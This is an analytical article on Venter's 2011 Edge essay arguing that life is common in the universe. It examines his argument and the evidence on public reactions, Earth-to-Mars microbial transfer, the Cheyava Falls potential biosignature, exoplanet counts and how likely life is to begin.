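# J. Craig Venter's "We Are Not Alone in the Universe" (2011)

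## What Venter claimed and why he offered it as a thinking tool

*We Are Not Alone In The Universe* (2011) is an essay of about 300 words by the American geneticist J. Craig Venter. He argues that life is probably common in the cosmos, that explorers will probably find microbes on Mars, and that intelligence will eventually arise wherever microbes live. He wrote it for Edge.org, an online magazine founded by the literary agent John Brockman, in answer to a question about which scientific concept would improve everybody's thinking. Its subject is astrobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, though no one has yet confirmed that such life exists. All the life biologists know descends from a single ancestral population on one planet. Venter generalizes from that planet to all the others, and the main question about his essay is how far he can justifiably do so.

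### Venter and the Edge question

Venter came to the subject from genetics. As Bryner (2026) recounts in *Craig Venter*, a profile built around his last interview, he served a year in Vietnam as a medic before his scientific career, and in 1995 he published the first genome sequence of a bacterium. In 2000 he and the government-backed Human Genome Project announced the sequence of the human genome. His method, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, breaks DNA into fragments, reads them and uses a computer to order them by their overlaps. In 2010 his team made the first self-replicating bacterial cell with a chemically synthesized genome. He also led a voyage that sequenced the genes of ocean microbes. He died in San Diego on 29 April 2026, aged 79, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute's *J. Craig Venter, genomics pioneer and founder of JCVI and Diploid Genomics* (2026).

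In 1998 Edge began asking a group of scientists, writers and artists one question a year. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested the 2011 question, which Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) explains using the intelligence researcher James Flynn's term "shorthand abstraction". This is a concept from science that has entered everyday language and that people can use as a single chunk when they think or argue. Flynn's examples include "market", "placebo" and "random sample". Contributors could draw on philosophy, law or economics as well as the natural sciences, if they offered a rigorous tool that fits in a phrase and has "broad application to understanding the world".

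Edge lists 165 contributors, but newspapers counted 164 replies, probably because two of the contributors appear as a pair. Brockman turned the answers into a book, *This Will Make You Smarter*, in 2012. Within days of Venter's entry, the journalist Jáuregui wrote about it in a column of 23 January 2011, which Edge reprinted in machine translation as *Cosmic De Venter Bet* (2011). Jáuregui called Venter the "biggest superstar of modern science" among the contributors and quoted his lines on the many origins of life and their effect on every human.

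### The argument in its own order

Venter does not number his steps. Laid out in the order in which he makes them, they are these:

1. Claim: no single discovery would have more impact on humanity than the discovery of life outside the solar system.
2. Premise: most cultural and social thinking takes a human-centred, Earth-centred view of life. (Venter clearly thinks the view mistaken, though he never quite says so.)
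3. Premise: Earth is a microbial planet, with a million microbial cells in each cubic centimetre of its waters and more than 100 trillion on and in each person.
4. Premise: some microbes are extremophiles, organisms that thrive in conditions lethal to most life. They grow in ice, above 100 °C or in strong acid, and microbes as a group can live on carbon dioxide, methane, sulfur or sugar.
5. Premise: over billions of years Earth has sent trillions of bacteria into space, and it has constantly exchanged material with Mars.
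6. Conclusion: it would be very surprising if explorers found no evidence of microbial life in the solar system, particularly on Mars.
7. Premise: astronomers have found many Earth-like planets and super-Earths (planets larger than Earth but smaller than the giant planets), and the astronomer Dimitar Sasselov puts their number in the galaxy at about 100,000.
8. Conclusion: the probability of finding life has risen greatly.
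9. Premise: the universe is young.
10. Conclusion: wherever there is microbial life, there will be intelligent life in the future.

The title covers at least four different claims, and Venter supports them very unequally.

Venter's fullest argument is for microbial life elsewhere in the solar system. He reasons that microbes are hardy and rocks travel between planets, so some microbes may have made the trip. Astrobiologists call this transfer of living organisms between worlds panspermia. The argument holds only if the microbes survived the journey and found somewhere to live, but he gives reasons that a biologist could check.

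Venter's argument for life around other stars is incomplete. The expected number of living planets is the number of suitable planets, *N*, multiplied by the probability *p* that life begins and persists on any one of them. Venter gives a value for *N* but not for *p*. More planets make life more probable for any fixed *p* above zero, but they don't necessarily make it probable. If *p* were one in a trillion, the expected number of living planets among 100,000 suitable ones would be one ten-millionth.

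Most of what is unknown about *p* comes from abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living chemistry. This matters for Venter's boldest claim, that there may be "millions of origins of life", by which he means origins unrelated by descent to life on Earth. He gives no reason to believe in them, and the phrase occurs only in a sentence about how people would feel on finding them. His case for Mars even works against this claim. A Martian microbe whose ancestors arrived in a rock from Earth would be distantly related to Earth's bacteria, so finding it would show that life travels, not that chemistry readily produces it. The more traffic there has been between the two planets, the weaker the evidence a Martian microbe would provide for a second origin.

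Venter discusses intelligent life in a single sentence, and his only support is that the universe is young. A long future gives unlikely events more time to happen, but whether it gives them enough depends on how unlikely they are and how long planets stay habitable, and Venter addresses neither. He also places this intelligence in the future, so he does not claim, as the title might suggest, that other intelligent life exists now. Even if every step of his argument were sound, humans could be the only intelligent species alive today.

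Specialists are more confident in some of these claims than in others. Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025), in *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life and Effects of Revealing Expert Consensus*, cite a survey of 521 astrobiologists led by the philosopher Peter Vickers. In it, 86.6% agreed that basic life likely exists beyond Earth, 67.4% agreed about complex life and 58.2% about intelligent life. These are opinions, since nobody has direct evidence on the question. Still, at least 28% of the respondents accepted some kind of alien life without endorsing alien intelligence, whereas Venter moves from one to the other in a single sentence.

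### A prediction or a tool?

Venter's entry is an odd match for Flynn's examples, "placebo" and "random sample", which name devices that people can use in many different cases. No observation could show a random sample to be false, but "We are not alone in the universe" is a statement of fact that may be wrong. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser answered the same Edge question with an entry called "We Are Unique", so the bare fact can hardly be what everybody's toolkit lacks.

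The better candidate for a thinking tool is Venter's opening criticism of the tendency to treat familiar life, especially large animals, as the standard for judging what else might be alive. Recognizing that Earth's life is one example changes the questions people ask. Someone who hears that a lake is too hot or acidic for life can ask which organisms couldn't live there. Someone designing an instrument to look for life on another planet can ask which features any living thing must have, and which are accidents that Earth's organisms inherited from a common ancestor.

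A thinking tool should remain useful even if the prediction that came with it fails. If Mars turned out to be sterile and centuries of searching around other stars found no life, the part of Venter's lesson about Earth would still hold. Microbes would still live in the oceans, the crust and the air in the numbers microbiologists have counted, and it would still be wrong to picture life as mainly plants and animals.

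The part about other planets would also survive, but in a weaker form than Venter gave it. We cannot tell from one example which of its features are typical, whether Earth is one of a million living worlds or the only one. This is a rule of caution, and it gives no more reason to expect a crowded universe than an empty one. A reader who took only this rule from the piece would not be misled if the title's claim were false.

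Venter breaks the rule himself by treating Earth as the standard case. He knows of one planet where microbes gave rise to intelligence, and he treats its history as a law for all planets. He also speaks of millions of origins of life, though he knows of only one.

### Would any discovery affect humanity more?

Venter opens with a claim about people, at least some of which psychologists can test. He "cannot imagine any single discovery that would have more impact on humanity", and he adds that finding life to be ubiquitous, with many origins, will profoundly affect every human. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018) describe disagreement among other scientists about this. Ramin Skibba suggested that even alien microbes could be "earth-shattering", while Christof Koch, Guy Consolmagno and Aaron Gronstal expected such a find to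 have little social or psychological effect.

Kwon and colleagues then ran what was, to their knowledge, the first test of how people respond to an actual announcement of alien microbes. They used software that calculates the percentage of words in a text that express positive feeling, negative feeling, reward or risk. In a pilot, they applied it to 15 press articles, seven of them about NASA's 1996 announcement of possible fossil microbes in a meteorite from Mars. Next, they asked American online workers to imagine that scientists had found microbes beyond Earth and to describe how they and humanity would react. In the last study, new participants each read one of two real New York Times articles and wrote down their reactions. One article was about the meteorite, and the other was about the synthetic cell that Venter's laboratory had announced in 2010.

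| Text analysed | Sample | Positive words (%) | Negative words (%) | Reward words (%) | Risk words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press articles on the meteorite | 7 articles | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Forecasts of one's own reaction | 501 people | 5.14 | 1.32 | 1.89 | 0.30 |
| Forecasts of humanity's reaction | 501 people | 3.81 | 2.97 | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| Reactions to the meteorite article | 256 people | 4.69 | 0.52 | 1.33 | 0.26 |
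| Reactions to the synthetic-cell article | 249 people | 5.10 | 2.01 | 1.88 | 1.05 |

Positive words outnumbered negative ones in every group. People expected humanity at large to take the news less happily than they would themselves. The positive tilt was stronger for the Martian microbes than for the synthetic cell, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). That difference comes entirely from the negative words, because people who read about the synthetic cell used more negative words but also slightly more positive ones.

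Venter predicted a large effect, which could be joyful or terrible, so the strength of people's feelings matters more for his claim than whether they were positive or negative. A rough measure of strength is the share of emotional words of either kind, which was about 5.2% for the meteorite and 7.1% for the synthetic cell. By this measure, people reacted more strongly to the work of Venter's own laboratory than to news of life on Mars. This is weak evidence because the authors did not test that comparison, the two articles differed in length, and the meteorite concerned fossils within the solar system, whereas Venter wrote about life beyond it. The participants were also all in the United States and wrote within minutes of reading, and a change in how people see their place in nature might take decades to show.

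Kwon and colleagues report one exception to the cheerful pattern, but it may be a mistake. People in the forecasting study also rated their agreement with two statements, one about concern over risks (average 4.00) and one about excitement over rewards (average 2.52). They conclude that people saw more risk than reward. But the scale they describe runs from 1 for strong agreement to 7 for strong disagreement, so these averages would mean that people were excited about the rewards and neutral about the risks. This reading fits much better with what the participants wrote in their own words, although people keener to avoid disease scored higher on the risk item, which is strange if a high score means a lack of concern.

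A follow-up extended the work to about 2,000 people in Britain, Australia, Canada, Mexico and Spain. Arizona State University's *Earth to aliens* (2019) reports that preliminary responses to both microbes and intelligent beings were almost uniformly positive, though the British thought contact with intelligent life was somewhat risky.

The discovery of alien life would confirm what many people already believe. In a YouGov poll, *Half of Americans believe aliens have visited Earth*, 56% of Americans said that aliens definitely or probably exist. In an online survey of 6,492 people in 88 countries, described in Müller's *Internationale Umfrage* (2026), 77.6% expected contact with alien intelligence at some point. Anyone could take part, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. A US poll of July 2026 came closer to asking about the size of the effect. It asked 3,005 adults how society would change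 on being told that intelligent aliens exist and have been visiting Earth. About 55% expected a change for the better, 18% a change for the worse and 27% no major change, according to Coast to Coast AM's *New Survey Explores Americans' Opinions on UFO Disclosure* (2026). If more than a quarter of people think that visitors would change little, it's hard to see a chemical trace of microbes on a distant planet affecting "every human". *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* also cites evidence that the field's appeal in the United States is "far from universal".

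Venter also pictured a single discovery, but the two big announcements of 2025 didn't fit that picture. In April, astronomers reported possible traces of a gas associated with life on K2-18b, a planet around another star. In September, NASA reported a potential sign of ancient life in a Martian rock nicknamed Cheyava Falls. For *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues emailed 1,270 astrobiologists after each announcement. Of the 496 who replied about K2-18b, 6.6% agreed that scientists had probably found life there, compared with 15.1% of the 424 who replied about the Martian rock. The lower figure was for the distant planet, the kind of case Venter had in mind. The surveys didn't measure public opinion, but they suggest that confidence in a discovery of alien life may grow slowly and amid dispute, with no particular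 day on which humanity finds out.

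## Earth's microbes and the case for life on Mars

Venter's picture of a microbial planet came largely from his own fieldwork. For a century, microbiologists had studied mainly the microbes that would grow in a laboratory dish. In *Life*, a talk at an Edge gathering, Venter (2007) said these were only about a tenth of a percent of the total. On the Sorcerer II expedition, named after his yacht, his team filtered seawater to sort its microbes by size. Without growing them first, the team sequenced all the DNA in each batch at once, using the shotgun method that had worked for the human genome.

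Marine microbiologists had told Venter that the Sargasso Sea, around Bermuda, was a desert, with too few nutrients for more than a few organisms. His team found "tens of thousands of organisms" in a barrel of its water. (He must have meant kinds of organism, since at a million cells per cubic centimetre a barrel would hold more than a hundred billion cells.) The first third of the voyage yielded roughly 6 million new genes, doubling the number in public databases. Almost every microbe near the surface carried a light-sensitive protein related to the pigments in human eyes and used it to turn sunlight into energy.

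Venter thought sunlight explained how microbes could live without nutrients. That can't be quite right, because sunlight supplies no nitrogen or phosphorus, but the experts had still wrongly assumed that life couldn't exist where their methods failed to find it. Scientists could make the same mistake on Mars by using the wrong instrument. The comparison is limited, though, because the Sargasso Sea is part of an ocean full of microbes, which have had billions of years to colonize every habitable part of it. Finding them there shows how well life spreads once it exists, but Mars may never have had any.

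### Checking the figures

Venter's figure of a million cells per cubic centimetre is a reasonable round number for surface seawater. Brand (2011) gives the same figure in *Microbes Run the World*, another answer to the same Edge question, but he took it from Venter. In the same sentence, Venter extends the figure to the Earth's crust and atmosphere, where it does not hold. Ordinary air holds at most about one bacterium per cubic centimetre, and counts in deep rock and sediment vary enormously from place to place.

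Venter's figure of more than 100 trillion microbes per person was standard in 2011 but is too high, though this doesn't affect his argument. Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016) estimated about 38 trillion bacteria in a typical man.

The extremophiles Venter describes are real. The microbe *Methanopyrus kandleri* has grown at 122 °C under high pressure, and species of *Picrophilus* grow in acid near pH 0. Other microbes grow in ice, but like the rest they need liquid water, which they find in thin, salty veins between the crystals.

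The claim about radiation needs more care because Venter wrote that some microbes "withstand" radiation, but that others "grow and thrive" in heat. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* can survive more than a million rads, over a thousand times the dose that would kill a person. *Life resists chemistry not conditions* explains why the difference between surviving and growing matters. Radiation harms a cell mainly by splitting the water inside it into reactive molecules, and experiments in space use dried cells, which have little water to split. Wet, active cells survive far less well. A dried microbe might therefore survive a journey through space without living there in any useful sense.

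Extremophiles widen the range of places where life can persist once it has started, but they provide little evidence about how easily it starts. A microbe in a boiling spring may descend from ancestors that lived somewhere milder. Biologists have found no extreme habitat that produced its own life independently. If each one had, Earth alone would supply several origins of life, and Venter's "millions of origins" would look much more plausible.

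### One tree of life, so far

In 2007 Venter said, "I don't necessarily buy that there is a single ancestor", and suggested there might be thousands. He had found hundreds or thousands of different genomes within each group of ocean microbes, apparently ancient lineages living side by side, although he had expected natural selection to leave only one or a few.

This diversity is compatible with a single origin of life. Bacteria swap genes, so two genes in the same cell can have different family histories, and the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) was a population rather than one cell. Even if Venter is right about thousands of ancestors, they could all descend from one case of abiogenesis.

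The evidence for common descent is strong. Theobald (2010) compared 23 proteins found throughout the living world and concluded that a single ancestry explains their sequences far better than several. His test used proteins that biologists already knew to be similar, which biases it towards that answer, but the nearly universal genetic code also supports common descent. Moody and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) as a microbe with about 2,600 proteins, comparable to many living bacteria. Much evolution must have come before it, and unrelated organisms that later died out may have lived alongside it.

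Venter's surveys couldn't have ruled out living microbes on Earth that are unrelated to known life, because a DNA sequencer finds only organisms that use DNA. The possibility came up in February 2011, a month after his essay appeared, at a public debate in which he took part. Arizona State University's *Scientists debate life's origins* reports that the physicist Paul Davies proposed looking for "Life 2.0" on Earth, since searching here is cheaper and easier than searching other planets. It might live where known organisms cannot, or among them.

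The physicist Lawrence Krauss gave two reasons why the search might fail. Established organisms could have crowded out any newcomer before it could spread, or chemistry might permit only one kind of genetic molecule, in which case life from a second origin would look just like ours. The first reason matters for Venter because new life may start easily and then be eaten, so the absence of a second kind of life on Earth is weak evidence that life rarely starts.

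Venter hinted at another approach, making life in the laboratory. But as he had explained in 2007, his synthetic cell doesn't test how life begins. His team put new DNA into a living cell and relied on the cell's existing protein-making machinery, which he called "cheating" if the aim was to build life from scratch.

### Could Earth's microbes have reached Mars?

Rocks certainly travel between planets, since collectors have found pieces of Mars on Earth. For life to travel with them, a whole chain of events has to succeed. Turyshev (2026), in *Natural Lithopanspermia to Earth*, writes the probability as

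*P*(seeding) = *P*(life) × *K* × *P*(establishment)

Here *P*(life) is the probability that the source planet has life, *K* is the probability that organisms survive the whole journey and arrive, and *P*(establishment) is the probability that the arrivals establish a lasting population. Turyshev considers journeys to Earth, but Venter's case is a journey from Earth to Mars, so *P*(life) is 1. His "trillions of bacteria" are only those that leave Earth, so his argument depends on *K* and *P*(establishment).

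To travel between planets, microbes must first survive being ejected. An asteroid strike melts or crushes much of the rock it hits, but near the surface the shock wave reflects and throws off fragments that are never exposed to the full pressure. The interior of one Martian meteorite, ALH84001, apparently stayed below about 40 °C during its launch and journey. In 2026 Zhao, Ramesh and colleagues tested the effect of pressure by putting *D. radiodurans* between two steel plates and striking them with a third. PNAS Nexus' *Microbe survives the pressures of impact-induced ejection from Mars* gives the maximum pressure as 3 gigapascals (GPa), or 30,000 times atmospheric pressure. About 95% of the cells survived 1.4 GPa and 60% survived 2.4 GPa, but at 2.9 GPa survival fell to between 10% and 0.01%, according to Starlust's *Microbes may survive asteroid impacts and travel between planets, new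 study finds*. Starlust puts the likely pressure on ejected rock at 5 GPa or more, so these results apply only to the most gently launched fragments. Escaping Earth also takes about five times as much energy per kilogram as escaping Mars.

**Transit.** Ultraviolet light kills exposed cells quickly, but a thin cover stops it. On the International Space Station, dried pellets of *D. radiodurans* at least half a millimetre thick survived for three years. Cosmic rays are the bigger problem on long journeys, and the Martian meteorites that scientists have dated spent between 350,000 and 16 million years in space. Turyshev estimates how deep in the rock a microbe would have to be:

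| Flight time | Depth of rock needed against radiation |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 1 mm to 1 cm |
| 100 to 10,000 years | 1 to 10 cm |
| 100,000 to 10 million years | 0.5 to 1 m |
| Over 100 million years | Far more than 1 m |

In a spherical rock of radius *R*, the share of the volume deeper than *d* is (1 − *d*/*R*)³. If microbes need 5 cm of cover, about 86% of the volume of a rock one metre in radius is safe, but if they need 50 cm, only 12.5% is. Most rocks are smaller, and for a mix of sizes up to that radius, Turyshev calculates that the safe share falls from 48% to 1.4% as the cover needed rises from 5 cm to 50 cm.

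A fast crossing would avoid most of this damage. Davis, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Could life have been transferred from Mars to Earth?*, simulated rocks leaving Mars and found that some reached Earth within a decade. To get enough hits, they gave Earth a radius of a million kilometres, more than twice the distance to the Moon. When the results are scaled to Earth's true size, each batch of 100,000 rocks produces between one and four hits in 10 million years. This is probably an underestimate, because the enlarged Earth removed rocks that the real Earth would have missed at first and might have met later. Still, fast crossings must be rare. The same team shone ultraviolet light on bacterial spores under a layer of dead bacteria for 16 days, and found that the spores died sooner under frequent short exposures than under longer ones at the same total dose. The experiment was far shorter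 than any crossing and did not include vacuum or cosmic rays.

A rock falling through Earth's atmosphere gets very hot on the outside, but the heat has little time to travel inwards. It reaches a depth of roughly 2√(*αt*), where *α* measures how quickly heat spreads through the rock and *t* is the heating time. For ordinary rock and a few minutes of heating, this is 2 to 6 cm. Mars's much thinner air would heat a rock less but also slow it less before it hit the ground.

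Rocks go from Mars to Earth far more often than from Earth to Mars. In *Seeding Life on the Moons of the Outer Planets via Lithopanspermia*, Worth, Sigurdsson and House (2013) followed about 100,000 simulated rocks for 10 million years. About 3% of those from Mars hit Earth, while 0.2% of those from Earth hit Mars. An earlier model had given 6% and 0.16%. A launch speed less than 5% above Earth's escape speed is enough for a rock to reach Mars, according to *Dynamics of escaping Earth ejecta and their collision probability* (2011). But most rocks that leave Earth fall back to it or drift inwards and hit Venus or the Sun.

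Worth and colleagues also estimate that impacts in the last 3.5 billion years launched about 300 million rocks from Earth, and 600 million from Mars, that were cool and large enough to protect microbes. Combining these numbers with the transfer rates gives about 30 arrivals on Earth for every one on Mars. Air & Space's *Could We Really All Be Martians?* cites an estimate of nearly 100 to one. Venter's argument therefore depends on the much rarer direction of his "exchange". Even so, several hundred thousand suitable rocks may have traveled from Earth to Mars, so some could well have delivered living cells.

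The case is weakest on whether Earth's microbes could grow on Mars. Mars today averages about −60 °C, its air pressure is less than 1% of Earth's, and its surface receives about ten times as much harmful ultraviolet, according to *Survival of NASA-cleanroom microbial isolates under simulated space and Martian conditions*. In *Assessing cell survival and biosignature preservation*, a microbe that likes heat and acid grew again after two weeks in Mars-like conditions, but researchers had first returned it to comfortable conditions, which a microbe arriving on Mars would not have. *Growth of microorganisms in a Martian regolith simulant at reduced water activity* comes closer. It reports DNA evidence that microbes may have multiplied in imitation Martian soil far drier than biologists had thought they could tolerate, though the experiment ran at 30 °C and Earth's air pressure.

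Early Mars was much more promising. It had rivers and lakes, and asteroids were striking both planets far more often. If Earth already had life by then, its microbes could have landed in water. Venter predicted only "evidence of microbial life", so fossils from that period would prove him right even if nothing lives on Mars today. His prediction is reasonable, but "very surprising" is too strong a term for finding no such evidence. No one knows how likely microbes are to establish themselves after arriving, and if the chance is tiny, several hundred thousand deliveries may all have failed.

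### Relatives or strangers?

The movement of microbes from Earth to Mars would weaken a Martian microbe as evidence of a second origin of life. Let *q* be the probability that life started independently on Mars, and *t* the probability that Earth's microbes colonized it. The probability that Mars has ever had life is then *q* + *t* − *qt*. If explorers find life there, the probability that Mars had an origin of its own is *q*/(*q* + *t* − *qt*).

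If *q* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and there is no transfer, Mars has a 1% chance of having had life, and any life found there must have begun there. If *t* is 50%, the chance of life rises to about 50%, but the chance that life found there began separately drops to 2%.

Venter had already recognized part of the problem in 2007, when he called the discovery of life on Mars "inevitable" but said it would not show which planet that life began on. He expected its genes to overlap with those on Earth. Since far more rocks travel from Mars to Earth than the other way, finding closely related life on Mars might even mean that Earth's life came from there, though life on both planets would still share one origin.

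Davies raised the same difficulty at the Arizona State University debate, and thought that finding Life 2.0 on Earth would avoid it. It would, but only because Life 2.0 is unrelated to us by definition. An equally foreign microbe on Mars would serve just as well. What matters is how it is built, and biologists could compare at least three features:

- **Handedness.** Amino acids come in mirror-image forms, and life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from the left-handed ones. Right-handed proteins on Mars would be strong evidence of a separate origin. Left-handed ones would show much less. If each origin settles on a hand by chance, half of all strangers would match us.
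- **Genetic code.** The code matches three-letter "words" in DNA or RNA with amino acids, and there are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to do it. A Martian microbe with our code would almost certainly be a relative, unless chemistry strongly favours that code.
- **Basic biochemistry.** A different genetic molecule, or a very different set of amino acids, would suggest a stranger. Krauss's point applies here: if chemistry allows only one workable system, a stranger could look like family.

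With enough genetic sequence, biologists might place a Martian relative on Earth's family tree and estimate when the two populations separated. According to Air & Space, the later life moved between the planets, the more similar the organisms would be.

Another solution is to look where rocks from Earth rarely go. At the debate, the planetary scientist Chris McKay suggested Europa and Enceladus, icy moons of Jupiter and Saturn with oceans under their surfaces. Worth and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that only about ten of every 600 million rocks leaving Earth reach Europa or Saturn's moon Titan. In their own simulations, such transfers are also possible but rare. Turyshev finds that natural transfer between planets of different stars is almost negligible. Even when the Sun and its sibling stars were still close together, the expected number of times that life from another system seeded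 Earth is about 0.00003 on optimistic assumptions. This counts against the suggestion in Venter's 2007 talk that life might travel around the universe, but it helps the claim in his essay, because life around another star would very probably have originated separately.

### What explorers have found on Mars

The best candidate for a sign of past life on Mars comes from Jezero Crater, which once held a lake. In *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars*, Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues (2025) describe mudstones that the Perseverance rover examined in a river valley at the crater's edge. One of them, Cheyava Falls, contains organic carbon and "leopard spots" up to a millimetre across. The spots have dark rims rich in iron phosphate, probably the mineral vivianite, and pale centres that contain iron sulfide, probably greigite.

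On Earth, microbes often produce this combination. They get energy by reacting organic matter with rusty iron or with sulfate, and vivianite and greigite form from the by-products. The Martian rocks with the strongest organic signal also had the most of these minerals and the least red colour, as we would expect if something used up the organic matter to change the iron.

Hurowitz and colleagues then tried to explain the rocks without life. The iron is fairly easy to explain, because many organic compounds can change it in the same way at 10 to 80 °C, and such compounds can form on Mars or arrive in meteorites. The sulfide is harder to explain because, without microbes, organic matter converts sulfate to sulfide extremely slowly below 150 to 200 °C, and the rocks show no clear sign of such heat. Volcanic gas could have supplied sulfide from elsewhere, but the rover had found no evidence of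 a source. They therefore call the spots a "potential biosignature", a feature that life could explain but that needs more data to settle its origin. The more general *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* urges similar caution, since each ingredient of such a pattern can arise without biology.

The spots offer modest support for Venter's prediction. Even if life made them, they would not show whether that life was related to life on Earth. Minerals can record what a microbe ate, but they carry no genetic code, and microbes from Earth and microbes with an independent origin could feed on the same iron and sulfate.

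Hurowitz and colleagues want laboratories on Earth to study the core that Perseverance drilled from the rock, but it is unclear when that will happen. David (2026), in *NASA’s New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*, recounts that NASA dropped its plan to collect the rover's samples after its estimated cost had grown to about $11 billion, with a return in 2040. Grossman (2026), in *NASA seems to be backing away from hunting for life on Mars*, reports that by June 2026 NASA's changing priorities had left the search for Martian life in limbo. In November the agency announced a new study of how to fetch the samples. The study starts in January 2027, with results expected the following winter, but it is not yet a mission.

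China may be the first to bring samples back from Mars. Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* that China plans to launch Tianwen-3 in 2028 and return samples in 2031. The European Space Agency also plans to launch a rover, Rosalind Franklin, in 2028, but the rover will not send anything back.

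## How many planets there are and how often life begins

Venter bases his case for life around other stars on Sasselov's estimate of the number of Earths and super-Earths in the galaxy, which he seems to misquote. He gives the estimate as 100,000, but Sasselov's own figure was about 100 million. The error weakens Venter's own case by making the number of planets a thousand times too low.

### Sasselov's estimate

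At the Edge gathering of August 2007, Venter asked how many super-Earths the universe contains. Sasselov answered for our galaxy, working it out as he spoke. The Milky Way has 200 to 300 billion stars. About 90% of them live for at least half a billion years, which he thought was long enough for complex chemistry, but only about a tenth of those have enough heavy elements to form suitable planets. That left about ten billion stars, and he expected 10% to 50% of them to have super-Earths. After discarding planets too close to their star or too far from it, he arrived at about a hundred million. He gave no percentage for this last step, but it must have kept only 2% to 10% of the planets.

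In *Planets large and small*, Sasselov (2010) repeated the figure of 100 million planets "with habitable potential". He said it came from the Drake equation, a series of fractions multiplied together that astronomers use to estimate how common life or civilizations are. It did not come from Kepler, the space telescope NASA launched in 2009 to detect planets by the slight dimming they cause as they cross their stars.

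Sasselov was clearing up confusion he had caused two weeks earlier with a TED talk, after which people believed that Kepler had found Earth-like planets. Kepler had found 706 candidates in 43 days of data, and a sizable fraction of them would turn out not to be planets. None of the candidates smaller than two Earth radii lay in a habitable zone, the range of distances from a star where a planet could have liquid water on its surface. By "Earth-like" Sasselov had meant made mostly of rock, but reporters took him to mean habitable. Venter's essay, published six months later, also moves quickly from "Earth and super-Earth-like planets" to a greater probability of finding life.

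Venter later came closer to Sasselov's estimate. In the Noema interview *A New Phase Of Evolution*, he said astronomers were discovering "millions of earths and super-earths" in the galaxy, though they had discovered far fewer.

### Planet counts since 2010

NASA's official count of planets around other stars reached 6,000 in September 2025, with more than 8,000 candidates awaiting confirmation, according to IPAC's *The NASA Exoplanet Archive Hits 6,000 Planets*. Space Explored's *How many exoplanets have been discovered?* puts the count at 6,080 as of 22 January 2026. The total matters less for Venter's purposes than what astronomers call η⊕ ("eta-Earth"), the average number of rocky planets in the habitable zone of a Sun-like star.

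*Are We There Yet?* (Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to measure how many Earth-sized planets per star orbit in the habitable zone. The Kepler team's final result was 0.37 to 0.60, or 0.58 to 0.88 with a wider habitable zone. These estimates depend heavily on definitions. In one analysis, lowering the minimum size of an "Earth-sized" planet from 0.75 to 0.5 Earth radii more than doubled the estimate.

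Steve Bryson led the work behind that final result, yet he and his co-authors now decline to recommend any figure. In *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*, Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025) note that published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and they attribute much of the difficulty to the Kepler telescope. The team counted a planet only after it had passed in front of its star three times. Kepler observed the same stars for only 1,420 days, so it could not detect planets with years longer than 710 days. Most Sun-like stars also flicker more than the Sun, and the telescope's heat-sensitive electronics produced false signals that repeated about every 372 days, almost the same period as an Earth twin's orbit. Eight years of observation would have made up for this, but a part needed for steady pointing failed after four. Astronomers therefore have to extrapolate from larger planets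 on shorter orbits.

A more recent estimate, from *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026), is lower. It accounts for companion stars that Kepler could not separate from its targets, whose light makes the dip in brightness from a passing planet look shallower. The paper estimates about 11 to 16 Earth-sized planets per 100 Sun-like stars in the narrower habitable zone and 17 to 25 in the wider one, depending on how common such companions are.

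Even the lowest of these figures is enough for Venter's argument. If only a tenth of the galaxy's 200 billion stars are Sun-like, 11 planets per 100 such stars gives about 2 billion planets. Many may lack water or air, and some of Sasselov's super-Earths should probably be excluded. He liked planets twice as wide as Earth because they are easier to study, but Bryson and colleagues put the usual upper limit for a rocky planet at about 1.6 times Earth's radius. His estimate of 100 million suitable planets still looks cautious.

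### Planets multiplied by origins

Given 100 million suitable planets in our galaxy, the expected number with life depends only on the chance that life begins on each. Sasselov told Venter in 2007 that there are about 10¹¹ galaxies, so if ours is typical, the observable universe has about 10¹⁹ suitable planets.

| Chance that life begins on a suitable planet | Expected living worlds in the Milky Way | Expected living worlds in the observable universe |
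|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 0.1 |

Finding twenty times as many suitable planets would multiply every entry in the last two columns by twenty, but we still wouldn't know which row is right.

With the middle row's chance of one in a trillion, we would almost certainly be alone in the galaxy, but there would be millions of living worlds elsewhere, about one for every 10,000 galaxies. Venter's title would be true, but probably nobody would ever confirm it.

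### Did life start early because it starts easily?

How soon life appeared on Earth is one clue to how likely it is to begin. Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago, and Moody and colleagues date the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) to about 4.2 billion years ago, so life seems to have begun within about 200 million years of the oceans forming. If it were difficult for life to begin, it would presumably have taken longer.

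Suppose life begins at random at a constant average rate λ, and we know that it began at some point within a window of length *W*. The probability density for a start at time *t* is then

λe^(−λ*t*) / (1 − e^(−λ*W*))

The top line accounts for life not beginning before *t* and then beginning at *t*. The bottom line limits the comparison to planets where life began within the window. If *t* is 0.2 billion years, *W* is 4.5 billion years (roughly the age of the Earth) and λ is 5 per billion years, the density is 1.84. This λ means an average wait of 200 million years and is close to the rate that fits best. As λ approaches zero, the density approaches 1/*W*, or 0.22, because a very rare event, if it happens, is about equally likely to happen at any time in the window. The early start therefore favours the fast rate over a very slow one by about 8 to 1.

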